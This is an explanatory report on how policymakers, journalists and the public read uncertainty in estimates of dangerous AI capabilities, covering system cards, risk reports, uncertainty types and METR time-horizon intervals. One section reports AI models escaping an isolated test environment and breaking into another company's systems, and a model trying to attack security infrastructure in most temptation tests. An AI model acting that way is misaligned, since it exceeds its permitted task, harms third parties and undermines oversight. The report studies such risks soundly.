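# How readers understand and misread uncertainty in estimates of dangerous AI capabilities

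## What an estimate of a dangerous capability says, and who reads it

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. Both the companies and outside evaluators publish their findings. An estimate of a dangerous capability is a statement about what a model can do in one of these areas. Hardly any of these estimates are certain, so their authors add ranges, hedging words or remarks about their confidence. Readers who took no part in the testing have to work out what these qualifications mean before they can act on the estimates.

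A capability evaluation is a test or study meant to show what a model can do. This report concerns evaluations of abilities that could cause severe harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

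A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to new kinds of weapon. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. In November 2026 it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

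Developers publish their results in two kinds of document. A system card describes the tests of one model and is released with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and covers subjects ranging from virology tests to the model's honesty under pressure. A risk report periodically judges the risk from all of a developer's models, including those that only its own staff use, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives two judgements for each danger. The "marginal" risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. A reader who takes the marginal risk for the absolute risk will misread the estimate even if they understand its uncertainty.

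### From test score to risk

The Mythos 5.1 card moves from test scores to a claim about capability, then to what an actor could do with the model, and then to a judgment of risk. Each inference needs information that the previous step does not supply. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus from end to end. Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. From these scores and other tests, the company concluded that the model's abilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", which concerns what a particular sort of person could accomplish with the model. Anthropic judged that, with its safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk in this category was low but not negligible.

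The score is uncertain, like any measurement, because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and evaluators can run only a limited number of tasks. The score also depends on how the test is built. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology exam that includes images, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful for CB-1, so a reader who ranks the models by them is claiming more than the company did.

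A score can overstate a model's capability because the test may not have measured what it was meant to. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported concerns about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became known more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test too, which is better evidence of the ability than the perfect score.

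A score can also be too low. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and when elicitation is weak, the score is only a lower bound. A model that refuses a task scores as if it could not do it, which is why Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safeguards. Grading can also produce errors in both directions on the same test. In a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, Anthropic warned that its automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Anthropic was "not confident" that differences between models on this test would carry over to real attempts.

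What somebody could do with a model depends on more than the model's capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to a person with bad intentions. To answer the second question, evaluators run uplift studies, which compare how well people do at a task with and without the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the problem to a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs (money, training, a laboratory), the model adds others, and what matters is how many are still missing.

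Two results given by CSIS show how much an estimate can leave out. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But writing a protocol is only one step, and a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The figure of 4.7 also compares odds, not success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (a made-up figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

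Much of the uncertainty at this step is about the people who use and rate the model. Experts differ about how useful the same model is. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it 0 on a scale that runs to 4. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

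Sometimes the actor is the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The risk of this kind of harm depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI later built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did, so no measure of capability would have predicted which of the two would try more often.

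The step to risk brings in how often anyone tries, how bad the result would be, and how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic's August risk report, in a line quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, splits each part of the risk from misaligned models into three factors:

risk = probability that the harmful event occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nothing mitigates

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the factors. It still helps explain why capability and risk can move separately. If a new model doubles the first factor but its safeguards cut the last from one half to one tenth, the product falls to two fifths of what it was. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, as when safeguards fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes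 an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

Readers can easily take a figure for one step as a figure for the last. Most of the precise numbers describe the start of the chain, while the risk at the end is usually described in a word, and a number is easier to remember and to put in a headline. The names of thresholds add to the confusion. OpenAI uses "Critical" for a degree of ability, though it sounds like a degree of danger, and it judged Astra fit for release at that level because of the safeguards around it. CSET and CSIS both warn against treating scores as measures of real-world risk, but neither offers data on how often readers do so.

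### The forms in which uncertainty is stated

The simplest estimate is a single number with no margin of error, such as the 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Readers have to guess how much the result might change if the test were repeated.

A range gives at least some of that information. For example, the evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that the model can complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) cited its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a "95% confidence interval of 1 hr 49 mins to 20 hrs 25 mins".

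Developers use probability words when no procedure gives them a number. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses such words throughout a long argument, rating some claims "very unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely".

Another kind of statement is that the evidence does not rule out a capability. OpenAI wrote "We cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), about three weeks before it concluded that Astra had them.

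A confidence statement describes how well supported an estimate is, not how probable the event is. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, like its earlier models, fell short of the CB-2 threshold. It added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", meaning that the same verdict now had weaker support.

Authors often combine the forms. The February report rated the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which joins a probability word to a statement of confidence. A reader who remembers only "low risk" misses the uncertainty.

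### Who reads the estimates

Policymakers have to decide whether to legislate, whether to buy a system, and what to demand from its developer. According to CSET, many of them are unclear about how evaluations work. They also need some information that no rating contains, such as how complete the evidence is. For example, the office of Rep. Casar, of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could now affirm that the three security incidents it had found were the only ones.

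Journalists choose which findings to put first, and that choice can give readers the wrong idea of what mattered even if every sentence in the story is accurate. When the August report came out, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the change in the misalignment rating and an unreleased internal model. The Next Web thought most of the coverage had done the same and so missed the most serious thing in the report, the gap in the biological safeguards.

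Security staff want to know whether the threat to their own systems has changed and what to fix first. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarizes the 186-page report for them and says that two of four threat models had "moved up in severity". Anthropic said it raised the misalignment rating because it had become less certain after recent incidents. The blog's phrase is fair shorthand for a higher rating, but a busy reader could take it to mean that Anthropic had found the potential harm to be worse.

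The general public has to decide whether to use these systems, how much to worry and what to ask of governments, but mostly sees the estimates second-hand, increasingly through chatbots and automatic summarisers. If one of these tools drops a qualification, the person relying on it never sees it. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary of the August report carried by the OECD's incident monitor, is labelled "AI generated". According to this summary, Anthropic will not release its internal Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, who worked through the report itself, thought the model might be too dangerous to release or might simply be specialised for internal work, so the summary appears to have given a reason that the report left open.

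### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a conclusion that contradicts what a statement asserts. For example, some readers take a METR time horizon of five hours to mean that the model can work alone for five hours. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors has explicitly rejected this reading, explaining that the figure refers to how long the tasks take people and that a model that solves them is usually much faster.

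A less obvious mistake is to read a precaution as a finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a precaution, which a developer can take because it does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. It would be wrong to report that Anthropic found Opus 5.5 able to help novices build weapons. But the reader is not always at fault. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", while later in the card it calls the question difficult to settle with full confidence and concludes that the model "may" cross the threshold. Someone who read only the summary would understand it correctly and still be more certain than the people who ran the tests.

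Disagreeing with an estimate is different from misreading it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR understood the rating and objected to the argument behind it. If such objections counted as misreadings, a developer could answer them just by explaining its wording again.

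Other statements are too vague to have a correct reading. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi went through Google's safety documents for its Gemini 4 model and complained of scores and results where he "had no way to tell what they meant". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he similarly complained about Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, asking what higher number on the biology tests would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, one reader may conclude that the model came close to the threshold and another that it was far below it, and neither would contradict anything Anthropic wrote.

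However, even a vague estimate can rule out some readings. "Low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so a reader who assumes either figure has not misread the word, but one who takes it to mean "more likely than not" has misread it.

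## Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of knowledge

A percentage is more precise than a word such as "low", but it may not show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty from chance, called aleatory uncertainty, remains even for someone who knows everything about the model, because the outcome varies from one attempt to the next. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, concerns a fact about the model that more evidence could reveal.

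Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, find both kinds of uncertainty in Barack Obama's decision to raid the compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. This uncertainty came from lack of knowledge, since bin Laden either was there or was not, and better intelligence could have settled the question. The raid's success also involved chance. It depended partly on machinery and on how the soldiers on each side performed that night, so the same raid, if repeated, would have sometimes worked and sometimes failed. People naturally measure a lack of knowledge by how confident they feel about the single case, and chance by how often similar cases turn out one way.

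### What "20%" can mean

Suppose evaluators write that there is a 20% probability that a model completes a certain cyberattack. This could mean that the model succeeds in one attempt out of five, a rate the evaluators know from running it many times. It could also mean that the model either always succeeds or always fails, and the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that it always succeeds. An attacker who tries once has a 20% chance of success in either case.

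Ten attempts separate them. The erratic model fails each time with probability 0.8, so it fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.8^10, about 0.107. The probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

With the unproven model the figure stays at 20%, because if an attacker's first attempt fails, the other nine will fail too. If a model without the ability could still succeed by luck once in a thousand attempts, the figure would rise to about 21%. If it could succeed once in a hundred, the figure would rise to about 28%.

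The multiplication works for the erratic model because the evaluators already know its rate, so one result gives them no information about the next. It fails for the unproven model because all ten attempts depend on the same unknown fact. The expected number of successes in ten attempts is two for both models, but the erratic model has a 77% chance of succeeding one to three times, while the unproven model will succeed either every time or never.

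The developer of the erratic model can greatly reduce the risk by limiting attempts. A limit of three would lower the attacker's chance of success from 89% to 49%. Monitoring also helps, since an attacker will fail four times on average before succeeding, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice. Neither measure does much about the unproven model, which would succeed on the first attempt if it could succeed at all. Its developer can restrict access or assume the model has the capability until it knows more, as Anthropic did when it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

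The two models also differ in how much the total harm could vary. If 100 attackers try once each, the expected number of successes is 20 in both cases. With the erratic model, the actual number will usually be between about 12 and 28. With the unproven model, there is an 80% probability that nobody succeeds and a 20% probability that all 100 do. The unproven model is therefore more dangerous for a company or government that could cope with 20 incidents but not with 100.

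The two kinds of uncertainty differ most in what further testing would add. The evaluators already know the erratic model's rate, so another run would teach them nothing about it. One run of the unproven model, however, could almost settle whether it has the ability. A success would show that it does, while a failure would lower the evaluators' 20% to zero, or to about 2% if "reliably" meant nine times in ten. So "20%" can be a reason to test again before release or a sign that enough testing has been done.

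The evaluators' sentence has no single correct reading. If they had written that the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, readers would be wrong to conclude that it probably cannot carry out the attack, since it sometimes does. If they had written that they were 20% sure the model had the ability, readers would be wrong to expect one success in every five tries.

### How people tell the two kinds apart

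Even young children seem to treat chance and ignorance differently. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six had to catch a block drawn from a bag of orange and green blocks by placing trays under an orange door, a green door or both. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children covered both doors. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most covered only one, though they knew no more about its colour.

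Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, investigated whether adults use different words for the two kinds of uncertainty. They compared "sure" wording ("I am 80% sure", or "confident" or "certain") with "chance" wording ("I think there is an 80% chance", or "likely" or "probability"). They found 965 usable statements in *The New York Times* from 2008 and 2009, 361 in sure wording and 604 in chance wording. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis judged whether the uncertainty in each statement came from the speaker's knowledge or from the outside world. Speakers used sure wording in 62% of the statements about gaps in their knowledge, compared with 37% of all statements. They used chance wording in 73% of the statements about the world, which is only modestly above the 63% for all statements, so the first result is stronger.

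Readers of a system card are in a similar position to the listeners in a study by the same team. In that study, 128 students each read ten pairs of statements, such as one from a player who was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament and one from a player who thought there was "a 70% chance" of winning. The students then decided which player had been thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of everyone in the tournament. The main analysis covered the 105 students who always assigned the two lines of thought to different speakers. On average, they matched 7.78 of the ten items as predicted, compared with the five expected from guessing. So listeners can tell the two phrasings apart, at least when they see both and are asked a question that directs them to the difference, but a system card provides neither the second phrasing nor the question.

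A later experiment suggests that the effect is small when people rate sentences instead of matching them. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, asked 192 people online to rate eight sentences about an 80% probability of rain. One four-point scale ran from thinking about the current signs (1) to thinking about how often such signs lead to rain (4), and people used it to rate what the speaker had in mind. Chance wording moved the average rating by only 0.13 towards frequency. Changing "I am" or "I think" to "it is" or "there is" moved a separate rating, of whether the sentence seemed to express opinion or fact, by 0.99. The two scales measure different things, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that readers notice more readily whether a statement sounds like somebody's opinion than which kind of uncertainty it expresses.

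Wording can also affect the person making the estimate. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students how probable it was that a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. The students learned how often Tom wore a cap and how strong an impression they had of seeing him in one. Those who filled in "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who filled in "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to the frequency. The average answers did not differ reliably between the two wordings. Someone who sees only the percentages therefore can't tell when two groups have relied on different evidence to reach similar estimates.

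### More extreme estimates of what seems knowable

In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) found that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when a question seems to have a knowable answer. They asked 75 basketball fans about an upcoming game between the Chicago Bulls and the Detroit Pistons. Fans who read only about that game gave the Bulls an average 72% chance of winning, while fans who also read that the teams would meet on two other dates gave them an average of 63% for the same game. The extra dates gave no information about which team was better, but they may have reminded the fans that results vary from game to game.

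The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured how knowable a question seemed. In one study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability, their estimates were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In another, 205 people answered questions on twelve topics. They answered 0% or 100% in 43% of cases when comparing the sizes of two oceans, but in only 2% when predicting a soccer match.

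Tannenbaum and colleagues explain this by how strongly people respond to evidence. In their model, the odds that a person gives equal the ratio of the evidence for the two possibilities, raised to a power *k*:

odds = (strength of evidence for A ÷ strength of evidence for B)^k

The estimates of *k* came from the answers of 199 people who compared the temperatures of American cities. *k* was 2.17 for average temperature over a year and 1.53 for temperature on a single arbitrary day. At these values, someone who rated one city twice as warm as another would give it about an 82% chance of being warmer over the year and about a 74% chance of being warmer on the day. Part of this difference is justified, because a yearly average is easier to predict than a single day's temperature.

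Differences between questions cannot explain the result of the last study, because everyone answered the same ones. One hundred students first guessed whether an X or an O would come next on a screen. Half had been told to look for a pattern and half that the order was random. They then all estimated which of two cities would be warmer on a future date. Those who had looked for a pattern gave estimates 2.9 percentage points more extreme. However, the first task hardly changed how knowable students rated the weather questions, so the experiment is better evidence that the task affected their estimates than that it did so by making the questions seem more knowable.

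More extreme estimates were not more accurate overall. In the three studies where Tannenbaum and colleagues could check the answers, people who saw a question as knowable were not right more often. Their estimates distinguished better between events that happened and events that did not (resolution), but their percentages matched the actual frequencies less well (calibration). The two effects roughly cancelled out.

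Whether a model has a dangerous ability is more like a question about oceans than one about soccer, because the answer already exists even if nobody has found it. If the result carries over, experts who estimate the probability of such an ability will tend to go too near 0% or 100%, and evaluators could counter this by reminding them how often similar judgements have been wrong. However, the participants made their own estimates, so the studies do not show how people respond to someone else's. A policymaker might read "20% sure" as "no", but that is a guess.

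### The wording of system cards

The following applications are inferences from experiments about poker, caps and rain. None of those experiments used sentences about AI models.

Anthropic's August risk report rated some claims "very unlikely" and others "somewhat likely", which are words for chance. If such a claim is about an existing model, such as whether it has an ability that the tests missed, the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and the wording is misleading. Readers may imagine a failure that affects one model in a thousand, when the company is unsure about this particular model and would remain unsure however many times it behaved well in the same tests.

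The Mythos 5.1 system card came closer to the wording that people use for gaps in knowledge. It said Anthropic was "not confident" that differences on its DNA test would carry over to real attempts. Readers should find it easier to take this as a limit of the evidence. In the experiment on rain, however, people heard "I am" statements as more subjective than "there is" statements, so some readers may treat an admission of ignorance as one team's opinion.

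A single word had an effect of only 0.13 on a four-point scale, so developers should not rely on readers to infer the kind of uncertainty from "sure" or "chance". It would be safer to state it explicitly, as in "the model succeeded in 20% of attempts" or "we think there is a one-in-five probability that the model has this ability, and we have not yet run the test that would settle it".

### Whether the distinction is real

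Many engineers and statisticians deny that the world contains two kinds of uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building a mathematical model sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Under this definition, two competent analysts could classify the same uncertainty differently. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would then count as epistemic.

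The same objection applies to the erratic model. A language model's answers usually vary because the software uses a random number generator to pick each word. Someone who knew the generator's starting value and every detail of the computation could in principle predict which attempts would succeed. The 20% would then reflect what the evaluators did not know about the generator.

Bayesians, who treat every probability as a degree of belief, have a further reason to doubt the distinction between chance and ignorance. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) imagine a person who flips a coin and covers it without looking. The result is now a fact, but the person should still give heads a probability of one half. If the right probability is the same before and after the flip, it seems to make no difference whether we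 call the uncertainty chance or ignorance.

The distinction makes no difference to a Bayesian placing a single bet, but it affects what they expect from a series of attempts and how they would change their minds after seeing a result. A Bayesian who gives both models a 20% probability of success on one attempt gives the erratic model an 89% probability of at least one success in ten attempts, and the unproven model 20%. After one failure, the Bayesian keeps the 20% estimate for the erratic model and lowers it for the unproven one. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore differ in what one expects to learn, even if chance does not exist in nature.

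Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, develop a version of this reply but reject the old vocabulary. They argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities and should start from a decision instead. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which more data would lower that loss. If the loss is the squared error of a prediction, the uncertainty is the variance. When success at the attack counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance for one attempt is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with both models. Unlimited testing would leave it at 0.16 for the erratic model and reduce it to zero for the unproven one.

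This drops the claim that the two categories exist in the world, but it still tells readers what they need to know, which is whether more testing would help. The answer depends on which tests the evaluators can run, but so does any decision about whether to wait for those tests. A report from PNNL, an American national laboratory, mentions a view among nuclear safety analysts that ambiguity about the category matters only if it affects the decision. It does in the 20% example, because a limit on attempts is useful under one reading and nearly useless under the other. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a method for assessing seismic hazard that goes further, in which analysts treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately and show users the full extent of the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

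### A success rate estimated from a few attempts

Real evaluations usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. When a model succeeds in some of a few runs, chance affects the result of each run, and evaluators have too few runs to estimate the success rate precisely. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in designing buildings to withstand wind. The wind varies by chance, and engineers have only limited records for estimating how much it varies. They understand the load better as they gather more data.

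Suppose a model has completed an attack once in eight attempts. Evaluators who began by regarding every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible should now put the probability of success on the next attempt at (1 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 20%. This is the same figure as before, but it now contains both kinds of uncertainty. If θ stands for the unknown success rate, the variance of the next result splits into two parts:

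total variance = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The first term is the uncertainty due to chance, averaged over the rates that are still plausible. The second is the uncertainty from not knowing the rate. In this example, the two terms are about 0.145 and 0.015 out of a total of 0.16, so lack of knowledge accounts for only 9% of the total.

That small share still matters over ten attempts because it affects all of them at once. If the true rate is very low, all ten may fail. Averaging over the plausible rates gives a 79% probability of at least one success, compared with 89% when the rate is known to be 20%.

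| What the evaluators know | Success on the next attempt | At least one success in ten | Share of variance from lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is exactly 20% | 20% | 89% | 0% |
| 19 successes in 98 attempts | 20% | 88% | 1% |
| 1 success in 8 attempts | 20% | 79% | 9% |
| 20% sure it always succeeds, otherwise it never does | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The row with 98 attempts shows what more testing could achieve if the estimate stayed at 20%. The extra testing would remove nearly all the uncertainty about the rate but none of the uncertainty from chance. In practice the estimate would probably move too, perhaps to 8% or 35%, and that would matter more to a developer than the change from 79% to 88%.

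These calculations assume eight attempts at the same task. If the evaluators tried eight different tasks once each, the single success could also mean that the model always solves one of the tasks and never solves the other seven. An attacker with one particular target would then gain nothing by trying again. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities. The overall rate is well established for that set, but the percentage alone does not show whether a second run would find the vulnerabilities that the model missed. The 50% in METR's time horizons is ambiguous in the same way. Evaluators could resolve this by running each task several times and publishing the results for each one.

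Sometimes repeating the same test would not reduce uncertainty, even though the uncertainty comes entirely from lack of knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with the example of a hidden switch that is either on or off. In one setting, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the switch, while in another, a single observation reveals the switch's position. Someone who collects data only in the first setting will know no more about the switch after a million observations than after none. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same sort would reduce and a part that only a different source of data can reduce. Mixing in some informative observations would help only if there were enough of them. If one in ten thousand is informative, a sample of a thousand will probably contain none.

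Young's proof concerns statistical prediction, but dangerous-capability tests can have the same structure. Suppose a model fails an attack because the evaluators gave it poor tools. Another thousand runs would establish its success rate with those tools very precisely, but would not show what it could do with better ones. Similarly, if a model refuses, a few runs of a version without the usual safeguards, like the one Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, can reveal an ability that thousands of refusals would have hidden.

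## Ranges and error bars

A range beside an estimate shows how far off the figure could be, but it reflects only the errors included in the calculation. Readers usually see two numbers and a percentage, with no list of those errors. METR's time horizon is the best case to study in AI, because METR publishes its data and has written at length about what its intervals omit. Its chart also has a very large audience. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety cite it as proof of coming catastrophe, though it measures neither.

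### From test results to a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To estimate how long a task takes a human, METR pays people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

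A note that METR published in March 2026 sets out the next step. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the task length, *t*, increases:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR's software searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so twenty similar tasks do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

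The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. The odds of success are (h ÷ t)^β, and a success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, then 1/β is about 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. If the slope were steeper, with β at 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they are not separate measurements. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its curve may flatten and its 80% horizon may fall.

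### Where the interval comes from

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which treats the tasks in the suite as a stand-in for all the tasks that could have been in it. A program draws task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task the same way. It then fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the recorded horizons, and the range of those left is the 95% interval.

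The interval therefore shows mainly how much the answer depends on which tasks METR happened to include. For most models this has amounted to a factor of about two in each direction. For the strongest models it has been larger:

| Model | Suite and method | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 tasks | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 tasks | 5h 20m | 2h 50m to 12h 9m | 2.3 |
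| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks, before the fix | about 14.5h | 6h to 98h | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks, after the fix | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 5.5 |

In March 2026, METR made the fix in the last row to correct a modelling mistake. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so the mistake had inflated the estimate. The fix lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by two and a half hours, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

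All four intervals extend further up than down. To find the point where a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly passes. Opus 4.6 passed so many tasks that METR had few left with which to locate that point, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the upper end is. Suppose the suite's 31 long tasks (eight hours or more) all took exactly eight hours and β stayed at 0.6. A model that passed 60% of them would have a horizon of about 16 hours. The horizon would be 33 hours at 70%, 81 at 80%, and 311 at 90%. Each step of ten percentage points is only about three tasks, so a random draw that omits a few hard families can add days to the horizon, while omitting a few easy ones can remove only hours. If the model passed every task, the data would set no upper limit. This is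 awkward for a developer who wants to show that a model falls short of a capability threshold, because that claim depends on the upper end.

Adding longer tasks narrows the interval temporarily. In early 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 then fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times, but within weeks the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6. In May, METR added a warning to the chart in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

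In November 2026, METR said that models were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 16-hour warning concerned the older suite, so it does not automatically apply to this figure. The ratio of 27 hours to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is also not an exact measure of improvement, because the two figures come from different tasks. METR also added open-ended work that software cannot easily mark. In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

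### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap treats each task's length as exact, although the human times are very noisy. The March note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Guesses matter most for the 31 longest tasks, since METR has human timings for only 5 of them.

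Noise in METR's estimates of task length biases the results for the strongest models. The tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the highest score in an exam is probably partly due to luck. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The same correction would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%.

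In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals by only 14%, because random errors in many tasks partly cancel. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. That change goes in the opposite direction from METR's correction, so a reader cannot simply take 30% off the published figure.

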